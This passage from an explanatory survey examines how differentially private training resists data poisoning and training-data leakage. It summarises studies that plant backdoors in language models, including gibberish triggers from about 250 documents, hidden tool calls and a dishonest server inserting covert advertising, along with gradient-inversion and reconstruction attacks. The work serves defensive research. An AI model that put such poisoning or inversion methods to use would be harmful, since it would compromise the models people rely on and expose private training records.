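The same paper reports that DP-SGD failed badly against gradient matching, with an attack success rate of 86.25%. The test provides little evidence about real private training, and so little evidence against the *Amulet* result, because it used a non-standard version of DP-SGD with a noise level of only 0.01. The network contained batch normalisation layers, which don't work with separate gradients for each record, so the team clipped the gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't limit any single record's share of the update.

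*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a more recent attack that combines poisoning with data theft by making a language model memorise sensitive records the attacker has never seen. The attack succeeded against DP at noise levels that left the model usable. The paper attributes this to DP limiting each record's influence on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss around them. That can't be the whole explanation, since DP covers anything computed from the parameters. More likely, the guarantees at those noise levels were too weak for the records concerned.

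### Earlier tests on text

Before the language-model experiment, most of the evidence came from much smaller models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, planted a trigger phrase in three datasets and trained three kinds of classifier on each. They reported the attack success rate minus the error rate on the same texts without the trigger. This removes the ordinary mistakes that complicate the comparison with ONION. The table gives their results for BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters.

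| Dataset | Training texts | Planted | No defence | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 25,000 | 100 | 90.7% | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% |
| DBPedia encyclopaedia entries | 560,000 | 500 | 75.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| TREC questions | 5,452 | 25 | 100% | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that clipping and noise work better together. This is clearly true at the settings in the table, but on two of the datasets a stricter setting of either one alone worked better than the combination. The clipping norm had to be 10 times smaller on the film reviews and 100 times smaller on DBPedia, whereas doubling the noise was enough on both. On the film reviews, raising the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 without clipping cut the attack's success rate to 4.3% with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 33.9% and 86.8% for the combination. On DBPedia,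 noise of 0.01 alone stopped the attack completely, and the model was still 99.1% accurate. The TREC questions were the only dataset where the combination gave protection that neither clipping nor noise could give alone without losing too much accuracy.

The effect of clipping was also abrupt. For a convolutional network on DBPedia, reducing the clipping norm from 0.0001 to 0.00001 cut the attack's success rate from 98.8% to 0.2%. Accuracy barely changed, so a defender who had never seen the attack would have had no reason to prefer either norm.

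The number of planted records poorly predicted how hard an attack was to stop. The defence was far less effective against the 25 planted questions in TREC than against the 500 planted entries in DBPedia. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the TREC questions are only about 11 words long, so the trigger makes up a larger part of each.

None of these models had a meaningful privacy guarantee. The useful noise multipliers were 0.1 or lower, and the paper reports no ε. The models also needed an average of 28.7 passes over the data, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training.

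### Earlier tests on images

Razmi and colleagues used privacy guarantees strong enough to be meaningful. In their main experiments in 2023, they took an image network already trained on public photographs and fine-tuned its final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a small patch on images from one class and labelled them as another. When the attacker altered half of the class, or 2,500 images, the undefended model was 91.2% accurate and the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time.

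At ε = 1, DP-SGD stopped the attack almost entirely when the attacker altered no more than a tenth of the class, but the attack's success rose as that share grew. Against 500 altered images, the weakest privacy setting the team found that kept attack success at or below 1% was ε = 2. At that setting, the model's accuracy was 88.7%, about 2.6 points below the undefended model.

Those 500 images were 1% of the training set. In the *Amulet* experiment, planting the same share of records succeeded half the time, even though privacy was stronger. The number of poisoned records that private training withstands on one task doesn't necessarily hold for another.

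More noise generally meant fewer successful attacks and lower accuracy. The effect of the clipping norm was erratic and depended on the optimiser and the learning rate, so stricter clipping is not always safer. Razmi and colleagues suspect that, with a low learning rate, heavy noise and strict clipping, the model could hardly learn the normal images but still picked up the trigger, which was striking and always the same.

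The published figures may somewhat overstate how well all the defences work. The team chose settings that combined high accuracy with low attack success, but a real defender can't measure the success of an undiscovered attack. Razmi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the clipping norm difficult to tune.

### Teacher voting and private labels

The best defence against the heaviest of these attacks was a version of PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) with its noise switched off, which outperformed DP-SGD. PATE divides the private data among many "teacher" models, so that each record reaches only one of them. A "student" model then learns from separate, unlabelled data, using the teachers' majority vote as the label for each example. The privacy comes from noise that PATE normally adds to the votes.

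The most effective setting was a threshold that made the student ignore any image on which too few teachers agreed. In the chosen CIFAR-10 setup, at least 180 of the 200 teachers had to agree. Teachers tend to disagree on images with the trigger because they have learned the backdoor to different degrees, so these images are often excluded from the student's training data. Raising the threshold reduced accuracy only slightly, while adding enough noise to the votes to defeat the backdoor reduced it greatly. At a high noise level, ε was still about 4.

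PATE shares this principle with Levine and Feizi's partition voting, and it has the same weakness, that each teacher is trained on very little data. Noiseless PATE reached only 85.0% accuracy against the lighter attack with 500 altered images, compared with 88.7% for DP-SGD, and took 220 seconds to train instead of 140. Teacher voting therefore looks most attractive when a defender expects heavy poisoning and has plenty of data.

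Razmi and colleagues also tried ALIBI, a form of label-only DP, which hides each record's label but not its contents. ALIBI adds noise to every label before training, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate what the label probably was. With 500 altered images, it kept attack success within 1% at ε = 2. It was 89.5% accurate, slightly better than DP-SGD, and trained in less than half the time. Its ε is not comparable with DP-SGD's, because DP-SGD's guarantee covers the whole record and ALIBI's covers only the label.

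Label-only DP suits this attack unusually well because the backdoor depends on wrong labels. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who plants correctly labelled records, as attackers of malware detectors often have to do.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that large training datasets do not dilute a poisoning attack. Researchers used to express the number of poisoned records an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that they would.

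The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

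Fine-tuning gave a similar result. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switched the model's answers into German needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs, the hundredfold increase in data raised the number needed by only about a sixth, though they warn that other formulas would fit almost as well. In *Amulet*, 67 records were enough against the undefended model, which is consistent with their range.

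The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies with the kind of backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to outside tools when triggered. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text varied with its size and how far training had progressed, so any fixed number is at best an approximation.

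A backdoor may also fade. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened theirs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of the correct behaviour cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. However, those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a defender would have to guess.

### What a constant count means for private training

The number of poisoned records an attacker needs hardly changes with the size of the dataset, which undermines any defence that relies on dilution. DP does not rely on dilution, and its guarantee is also stated as a number of records, regardless of dataset size. In principle, a larger dataset helps the defender. If the batch size, noise multiplier and number of passes stay the same, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. A dataset 100 times as large therefore gives an ε about a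 tenth as large, which covers about ten times as many planted records.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, a certified vote with a 99% majority could withstand about 48 changed records. With the same training settings, it would withstand 250 if the dataset had roughly 1.3 million records, a realistic size for a malware dataset. But the certificate still requires hundreds of models or more to vote, which is hardly practical for a large language model.

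A larger dataset also gives an attacker more opportunities. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a web dataset of 400 million, for about $60. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that outsiders can get planted text into language-model training data at a practical scale.

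If private training multiplied the 250 documents an attacker needs by 10 to 100, as in *Amulet*, the attacker would need 2,500 to 25,000. This is a rough extrapolation from fine-tuning to training from scratch, and text may cost more to plant than images. Still, needing that many documents would not deter an attacker who can plant tens of thousands of records so cheaply.

Some of that increase might also be possible without private training. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Souly and colleagues also found that attacks needed more planted examples when these were packed densely into batches, perhaps because the model has to train on them in a certain number of separate steps. Private training usually involves slower learning and larger batches, both of which may raise the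 number of planted examples an attacker needs, even apart from the effect of the noise.

Private training is probably most useful for smaller, curated datasets, such as fine-tuning data from outside contractors, where an attacker would struggle to plant more than a few dozen records. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the poisoning of public web pages. A malware detector that learns from public uploads is more exposed, because anyone can submit hundreds of variants of a file. With hundreds of poisoned records, DP-SGD stopped only about half of the attacks on the Llama model.

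## How far noise stops training data from leaking

The same amount of noise should protect better against leakage than against poisoning, because differential privacy gives its strongest guarantee for a single record. An attacker can plant more records if one is too weak, but a particular file that someone wants to recover from a malware detector usually appears only once in the training data. The amount of noise needed to prevent leakage depends on whether the attacker wants to learn that a record was in the data or to rebuild its contents, and on what the attacker already knows.

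### Reading a record off its gradient

Anyone who sees the gradient on one record can sometimes recover the record with a single division. Take the toy malware detector again and give it a bias b, a parameter that shifts every score by the same amount: s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + b. With the loss (s − y)², the gradient on one file is

2(s − y) · (x₁, x₂, 1)

The last coordinate, which belongs to the bias, is 2(s − y). Dividing the other two coordinates by it gives x₁ and x₂.

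The same division works on any fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. Write one output as z = a · x + b, where a is its list of weights, and let L be the loss. The chain rule gives a gradient of (∂L/∂z) · x for the weights and ∂L/∂z for the bias, so

x = (gradient for a) / (gradient for b)

whenever the bias gradient is not zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that the gradient determines the input uniquely in a network that begins with such layers. A detector that feeds a table of measurements into fully connected layers therefore exposes the whole record to anyone who sees its gradient. In image classifiers these layers usually come last, and the division recovers only the processed features that reach them.

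Clipping does not prevent this, because it multiplies every coordinate by the same number and so keeps their ratios the same. The table shows the gradient for a file with measurements (3, 5) and 2(s − y) = 0.4, clipped to length 1. The last two rows use the same random draw at two noise levels.

| Gradient the attacker sees | Values | File recovered by division |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | (1.20, 2.00, 0.40) | (3, 5) |
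| Clipped | (0.51, 0.85, 0.17) | (3, 5) |
| Clipped, σ = 0.01 | (0.51, 0.84, 0.16) | (3.2, 5.2) |
| Clipped, σ = 1 | (1.01, 0.15, −0.73) | (−1.4, −0.2) |

Batching gives training records some protection even without noise. If the attacker sees only the sum of several records' gradients, dividing an output's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted average of the records. But if an output responds to only one record in the batch, the attacker can still recover that record exactly from the output's gradient.

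### Searching for a matching input

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which do not allow this division. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced it with a search:

1. Start with a random input and a random label.
2. Compute the model's gradient on them.
3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and the observed one.
4. Adjust the input and label to shrink the distance, and return to step 2.

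As the gradient of the invented input approaches that of the real input, the invented input comes to match the real one. The attack recovered digits, house numbers, photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. From the gradients of the language model BERT, it recovered most of the wording of sentences from a conference website. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the networks were untrained and the batches held at most eight images.

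Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on trained networks and larger photographs by comparing only the direction of the gradients. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model has learned the record, while its direction depends on the record's content. They could still recover several images from the averaged gradients of 100. Clipping a single record's gradient does not affect the attack, because it changes only the gradient's length.

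*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* points out that an attacker needs the model as well as the gradient to recover training data. A federated server always has both. Gradients from early rounds also reveal more than later ones, so noise that is just strong enough late in training may be too weak at the start.

Zhu and colleagues tested noise as a defence on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

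| Variance of the added noise | Model accuracy | Recognisable images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes, with flaws |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | No |

In this 2019 test, noise stopped the attack only at levels that badly damaged the model. But the team did not clip the gradients first, so none of these rows has a finite ε. The test also covers only one attack, and a better one might succeed despite more noise, which only a mathematical bound can rule out.

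### Limits on membership inference

A membership inference test has a true-positive rate, the share of training records it correctly identifies, and a false-positive rate, the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records. The definition of DP ties the two together. If S is the set of outcomes on which the attacker answers "yes, it was in the data", then

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

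An attacker who guesses blindly and accepts 1% false positives will also identify 1% of the training records. The table shows how much better a real attacker could do at the same false-positive rate, with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Limit from the formula above | Limit from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 26% |

The right-hand column uses Gaussian DP, under which the true-positive rate cannot exceed Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ). This bound applies when the training run behaves like one Gaussian mechanism, which is roughly true of runs with many small noisy steps. A single pair of ε and δ describes such a run poorly, especially when ε is large.

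*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 99.97% of the time and lie otherwise. The survey satisfies DP with ε = 8 but protects practically nobody. The review also reports that Apple has used ε values between 6 and 43, and that one of the inventors of DP considered values as high as 14 pointless. It concludes that most private machine learning adds noise without providing a real guarantee, so developers have to measure the privacy they get.

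The survey is a fair illustration of the leakage that ε = 8 permits, but Gaussian noise leaks less at the same ε. Even so, an attacker who identifies 26% of the training records at a 1% false positive rate is a serious problem if membership in the training set is itself sensitive. It might be for a malware detector, since malware authors would learn from a match that defenders already have their file.

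### Limits on reconstruction

Rebuilding a whole record takes far more information than answering one yes-or-no question about it. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an extreme case, in which the attacker has the trained model and knows every training record except one.

This attacker needs no access to gradients during training when the model is an ordinary logistic regression. Once training has fully converged, all the records' gradients add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the others. The attacker can compute that sum and divide by the bias coordinate, as before. For neural networks, Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing record from a model's parameters. It recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

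Their bound on what DP permits starts from the attacker's prior knowledge. Let κ be the best chance of guessing the record closely enough without seeing the model. When δ = 0,

chance of reconstruction ≤ κ · e^ε

If the developer had left the record out, the model would contain no information about it, and the attacker's probability of success would be at most κ. Including the record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

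The bound reaches 100% at an ε of only 0.7 for a yes-or-no secret, where κ is one half, but not until ε is about 89 for a random 128-bit encryption key, where κ is 2⁻¹²⁸. An ε too large to hide membership can therefore still prevent reconstruction. Balle and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions on the attacker's prior knowledge, reconstruction stays unlikely as long as ε grows more slowly than the number of values in a record.

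For DP-SGD that uses the whole dataset at each of T steps, the same argument gives

chance of reconstruction ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/(2σ²)))²)

as long as the first square root is the larger. With 100 steps and σ = 6, which corresponds to an ε of about 8, an attacker with a one-in-a-million prior chance can succeed at most 0.16% of the time.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tightened the bound and built an attack that nearly reached it. For full-batch training, the Gaussian curve gives the bound directly as Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), which is the membership formula with κ in place of the false-positive rate.

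| Prior chance of guessing the record | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 6 | About 2 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 13 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 130,000 |

The top row is the most worrying for defenders because network records contain many fields with few plausible values, and ε = 8 does little to stop an attacker who has narrowed a field down to ten candidates. What counts as a reconstruction is also a choice. A blurred photograph still violates privacy if the number plate is legible, so κ has to describe the chance of guessing the sensitive part.

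Without a shortlist of candidates, attacks have needed very large values of ε. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker every noisy gradient and every other training record. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An earlier attack by Balle and colleagues, which used only the finished model, failed at every reasonable setting of DP.

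Hayes and colleagues also found that training runs with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in how often reconstruction succeeds, depending on settings such as the amount of noise and the number of steps. A developer who cares mainly about reconstruction should calculate that risk from the actual settings instead of inferring it from ε.

Another approach limits how accurate a reconstruction can be, whatever its probability. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) proves lower bounds on the mean squared error of a reconstruction. One bound, as Hayes and colleagues state it, is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)). At ε = 8 that is 0.00008 for pixels between 0 and 1, an error too small to see. The bounds also assume that the attacker starts with no expectations about the data, whereas real attackers know, for example, that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

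### When the attacker also plants records

Attackers can poison training data to make a model leak more about someone else's record. DP still limits that leakage, because its guarantee holds for any two datasets that differ in one record, even if the attacker wrote all the others. The limits on membership inference and reconstruction for the target's record therefore stay the same however many records the attacker plants.

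An attacker who can add training data can push a model's actual leakage closer to the limit set by ε. In ordinary use, a model often leaks much less than this limit, which may tempt a developer to choose a large ε. That margin is less dependable for a malware detector trained on public uploads, because outsiders can add files designed to expose a particular record.

The attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* ranked the secret first only in runs with an infinite ε. At ε = 10 for each training record, it only placed the secret among its top 100 candidates.

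### Secrets the guarantee does not cover

A secret that appears in k records gets only the group guarantee, which in Gaussian terms replaces μ with kμ. For example, an attacker might have a one-in-a-million prior chance of guessing an internal password. If the password appears in one record at ε = 1, the attacker's chance is at most 1 in 270,000. If it appears in ten, μ rises from 0.27 to 2.7 and the limit becomes about 1 in 50.

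Real attacks may fall far short of this limit, as they did against the repeated contact details in the experiment by Noor, Lyu and Jiang. But a company that needs a guarantee for repeated secrets has to remove the duplicates or choose a larger privacy unit, such as one machine or one customer.

DP also does not hide facts about the dataset as a whole, since learning those facts is the purpose of training. An intrusion detector trained on one company's traffic may reveal which services the company runs, because thousands of connections reflect them. Balle and colleagues note that this kind of inference generally does not compromise individuals, though it can recover, for example, the share of a minority group in the data. This is less reassuring for a company that supplied all the data, because facts about the dataset are then facts about the company.

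In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that repeatedly queries a face classifier to construct a representative image of one class. The attack succeeded 73% of the time without a defence. Their defence, which steadies the model's answers to similar inputs, reduced this to 21% at 98.4% accuracy. DP-SGD reached a comparable rate only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. They attribute the gap to DP-SGD limiting what the model memorises about each record, while the attack uses what the predictions reveal about the class. If all the pictures in a class show one person, a guarantee for each picture gives that person little protection.

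Finally, the ε of a finished model says nothing about updates that a server sees before anyone adds noise.

### Measuring leakage with audits

The bounds above are ceilings on leakage. A privacy audit provides a floor, because a successful attack proves that ε is at least a certain size. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used poisoning for this purpose:

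1. Train many models on a clean dataset, and as many on a copy in which planted records replace k of the originals.
2. Run a test on each model that tries to detect the planted records.
3. Record the share of poisoned models that the test flags, p₁, and the share of clean models that it flags, p₀.
4. To allow for chance, replace p₁ with a cautious lower estimate and p₀ with a cautious upper one.

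When δ = 0, group privacy allows p₁ to be at most e^(kε) times p₀, so

ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(p₁/p₀)

Suppose the tester plants four records, trains 500 models with them and 500 without, and the test flags 450 of the poisoned models and 50 of the clean ones. Cautious estimates of the two flag rates at 99% confidence are about 0.86 and 0.14, which puts ε at 0.45 or more. The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. With one planted record and 500 models of each kind, the limit is about 4.5, even for a perfect test.

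A standard backdoor attack worked poorly as a privacy audit. On Fashion-MNIST, with clipping but no noise, it gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11. The true ε without noise is infinite, and the bound was low because clipping had greatly weakened the attack. A low audit result can therefore be misleading, since a developer who had tried only this backdoor might have concluded that clipping alone gave excellent privacy.

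Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea designed a poisoning attack to work despite gradient clipping. They used it to establish lower bounds on privacy leakage that were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within a factor of about ten of the theoretical upper bound. Previous mathematical improvements had reduced that upper bound more than a thousandfold, but the new lower bounds ruled out another reduction of that size.

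Hayes and colleagues cite a later audit, from 2021, in which an attacker who saw every noisy gradient could extract as much as the theory allows. They also cite proofs that, in some settings, the privacy guarantee is stronger against an attacker who sees only the finished model. An antivirus company that publishes just its final detector may therefore leak less than its ε suggests. Participants in federated training receive a new model every round, so their access is much closer to that of an attacker who sees every noisy gradient.

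The same caution applies to claims that developers can do without DP. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues found in experiments that standard techniques against overfitting gave a better balance of accuracy, speed and measured privacy than DP did. But measured privacy covers only the attacks that the tester tried, and the Fashion-MNIST result shows how far it can be from the worst case.

### Errors in the code

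An audit that finds more leakage than the theory permits points to a mistake in either the program or its analysis. Wang and colleagues found one such mistake in the standard analysis, which omits the division step. Earlier audits could not have noticed the omission because they tested the noisy sum without the division.

Suppose the program divides by the expected batch size, which is q times the number of records N. Adding one record makes the divisor larger by a fraction 1/N, and the noise in every parameter shrinks by the same fraction. Each parameter gives the attacker one more sample of the noise, so with d parameters the attacker can measure its spread in a single step to within a fraction of about 1/√(2d). For 1,000 records, the extra record changes the spread by 0.1%, which the attacker can start to notice with around 500,000 parameters. For 60,000 records, the attacker would need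 1.8 billion parameters, or fewer parameters observed over many steps.

Meta's Opacus library has used three different divisors. Version 0.13 divided by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and versions from 1.5 on by the expected size rounded down. Rounding doesn't remove the leak. One extra record seldom changes the rounded number, but when it does, the divisor changes by a whole unit, and DP has to cover that case too. Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee can be significantly weaker than reported, even for large datasets. Dividing by a constant chosen independently of the data would avoid the leak.

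Ponomareva and colleagues warned of a similar gap when developers shuffle their data but report the ε for random sampling. The proof for random sampling relies on the attacker not knowing whether a record took part, but a shuffled record always enters one batch in every pass.

### Recent tests of noise against inversion

Gradient inversion may threaten images less than the early demonstrations suggested. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested attacks on image classification and object detection, and found that resistance increased as the networks and training systems became more realistic. It concludes that reconstruction is improbable in modern, performance-optimised systems, even when the batch holds a single image. An evaluation of noise therefore needs an undefended model for comparison, because some of the protection may come from the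 network itself.

That conclusion assumes that the server is curious but follows the rules. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues point out in *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) that a server can also control which parameters each client receives and watch the same client over many rounds. They add that clients gain some protection by training for several steps before they report, because the server then sees only the start and end of that training.

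Training fewer parameters does not remove the risk of leakage. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked vision transformers, a type of image network, in which clients trained only a compact add-on. The attack recovered the meaning of images despite clipping at C = 4 or mild noise (standard deviation 0.01). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 substantially degraded the reconstructions.

Neither noise level gives a meaningful privacy guarantee. In the combined defence, the experimenters clipped the gradients after adding the noise, whereas DP-SGD clips first. Even in the right order, with C = 4 and δ = 0.00001, a single step would have an ε of about 970 with noise of 0.1 and about 82,000 with noise of 0.01. The attack weakened at an ε near 970, which fits the finding of Hayes and colleagues that reconstruction on CIFAR-10 started to work well only above 1,000. Noise far too weak to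 hide whether an example was in the training data can therefore still degrade the images an attacker reconstructs.

It is uncertain how long such weak noise will keep working. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, used image generators that work by removing noise, and recovered better pictures from noisy gradients than earlier attacks had. A good image generator raises κ, the term in the reconstruction bound for the attacker's chance of producing a close match before seeing any gradient. The bound still holds, but a developer who estimated κ from the number of pixels would have greatly overestimated the protection.

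The same problem occurs with text at a much larger ε. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, studied a dishonest server that recovers training text from clients' updates to a large language model, then uses the text to plant hidden advertising. Clients clipped their updates to length 5 and added noise with σ = 0.0001, the most that training could tolerate. This gives an ε of about 50 million for one update. The team says this is not a practical DP defence.

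The noise made the recovered text less faithful, and the planted advertising resembled what the server could have written without client data. The backdoor still worked almost every time, because a server that controls the final model can plant one even with the noise. Hiding individual updates with cryptography did not stop the attack either, since the sum of the updates still revealed enough about the training text.

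The noise damaged the model's normal performance more than it weakened the backdoor. An eight-billion-parameter model's average score for answer quality on medical questions fell from 7.7 to 3.7 out of 10. Each parameter received very little noise, but across all eight billion, the noise vector had a length of about 45, nine times the maximum that clipping allowed for an update.

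## Why larger models lose more accuracy under noise

Private training adds separate noise for each parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total. This is how a tiny amount per parameter damaged the eight-billion-parameter medical model. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Theorems from 2014 imply that, in the worst case, the error of private training must grow with the number of parameters. Yet developers have since fine-tuned very large models privately with little loss of accuracy.

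### Features, parameters and records

In papers on private training, "high-dimensional" can mean that the data have many input features, that the model has many parameters, or that there are few records for each parameter. These conditions often occur together. Adult, a census dataset, has 14 attributes per person, which become 108 features once every possible answer has its own yes-or-no column. Logistic regression on those features has 109 parameters. A neural network whose first layer has 128 units has 13,952 parameters in that layer alone.

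Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2022), in *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection*, varied the number of features without changing the task. They labelled each record by the sum of its features, then split every feature into smaller ones with the same total. Training without differential privacy always reached 100% accuracy. At ε = 0.0355, private training reached 85.8% with 10 features, 84.5% with 100 and 59.8% with 1,000. Each extra feature added a parameter, which brought more noise.

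More training records can offset the accuracy that a larger model loses to noise. On MNIST digits at ε = 1, a small network needed 13,574 training images to reach 85% accuracy, and a much larger one needed 19,145. The difference between the networks disappeared above about 500,000 images. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the larger datasets repeated them, and the stated ε covers only one copy of each image.

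### The noise in one step

With d parameters, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the summed gradient has a typical length of σC√d. Dividing by the batch size B to get the average gives

noise length ≈ σC√d / B

The signal is the average of B clipped gradients, so its length is at most C. It is usually much shorter, because the gradients in a batch point in different directions. The table shows the noise length for C = 1 and σ = 1.

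| Parameters | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 32 | 0.32 |

With batches of 1,000, the noise on a million-parameter model is as long as the largest possible signal.

Larger batches look like an easy remedy, but they also require a larger σ for the same ε, because each record takes part more often. With n records in the dataset and T steps, ε grows roughly as (B/n)√T/σ, provided that σ is about 1 or more. A fixed ε therefore requires

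σ ≈ cB√T / (nε)

where c is about 5 at δ = 0.00001. Over the whole run, the signal can add up to at most T times C. The noise partly cancels, so it adds up to only √T times its length in one step. The ratio between them is

total noise / largest total signal ≈ σ√d / (B√T) ≈ c√d / (nε)

The ratio of total noise to the largest possible signal does not depend on the batch size or the number of steps. With 60,000 records and ε = 1, the noise is about 8% of that signal for a model with a million parameters and 2.6 times the signal for one with a billion.

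### The worst case

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) that, on the worst-case convex problem, any private method's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least about √d/(nε). Here d is the number of parameters and n is the number of records in the whole training set. A noisy form of SGD achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. A model with four times as many parameters therefore needs twice as many records to keep the same bound at the same ε. The result assumes that one record's gradient has length at most 1 and that the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1. (The paper uses the total loss over all n records, so its bound is √d/ε.) If δ has to be zero, the error grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

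The proof of this limit uses simple losses. In effect, the task is to publish the averages of d separate, equally important yes-or-no attributes, so noise is equally harmful in every direction.

### Networks trained from scratch

Experiments on neural networks mostly agree with the theorem, although it covers only convex losses. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 5. ResNet-50 did much worse on test images than the smaller ResNet-18, though the two were equally accurate without noise. They also proved that a simple two-class classifier approaches random guessing as the number of features grows. The proof assumes that noise is added to the data instead of the gradients, so it only illustrates what may happen in DP-SGD.

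*DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared twelve private training methods on images, also notes that smaller models tend to do better under standard DP-SGD. In one comparison by Bao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a network with 636,938 parameters reached 57.1% accuracy in ordinary training, while one with 19,914 parameters reached 45.4%. With private training at ε = 2.34, the larger network reached only 40.1% and the smaller one 43.7%.

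Bao and colleagues define the "crossover epsilon" as the ε at which two models are equally accurate. For pairs of large and small fully connected networks on four image datasets, it was around 10,000, so the small network was better at any meaningful level of privacy. On MNIST, however, a simpler kind of model, logistic regression, was best only below an ε of about 0.25, and a convolutional network was best above 0.5.

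### Directions that matter

The noise vector is long because it spreads over d directions. In any single direction, its standard deviation is σC/B regardless of model size, which is 0.001 for C = 1, σ = 1 and batches of 1,000. A signal concentrated in a few directions easily stands out above this noise.

The harm done by noise in the other directions depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model sits at a minimum of the loss, and a random step with standard deviation s in every direction moves it away. The loss rises by about

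½s² · (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁ is the curvature in the first direction, and so on. With s = 0.001 and a curvature of 1 in all of a million directions, the rise is 0.5. If only 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, it is 0.00005. The second model has a million parameters, but the noise harms it no more than it would harm a model with 100.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, proved a result of this kind for convex losses. Their condition concerns how much of the gradient remains after removing its components in k well-chosen directions. If the greatest remaining length shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c), for some c above one half, the error of DP-SGD grows at most as

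(√ln(1/δ) / (nε))^(2c/(1+2c))

The number of parameters no longer appears in the error rate. Ignoring constant factors, with c = 1, 60,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the error is the same as the 2014 rate would give for a model with about 680 parameters.

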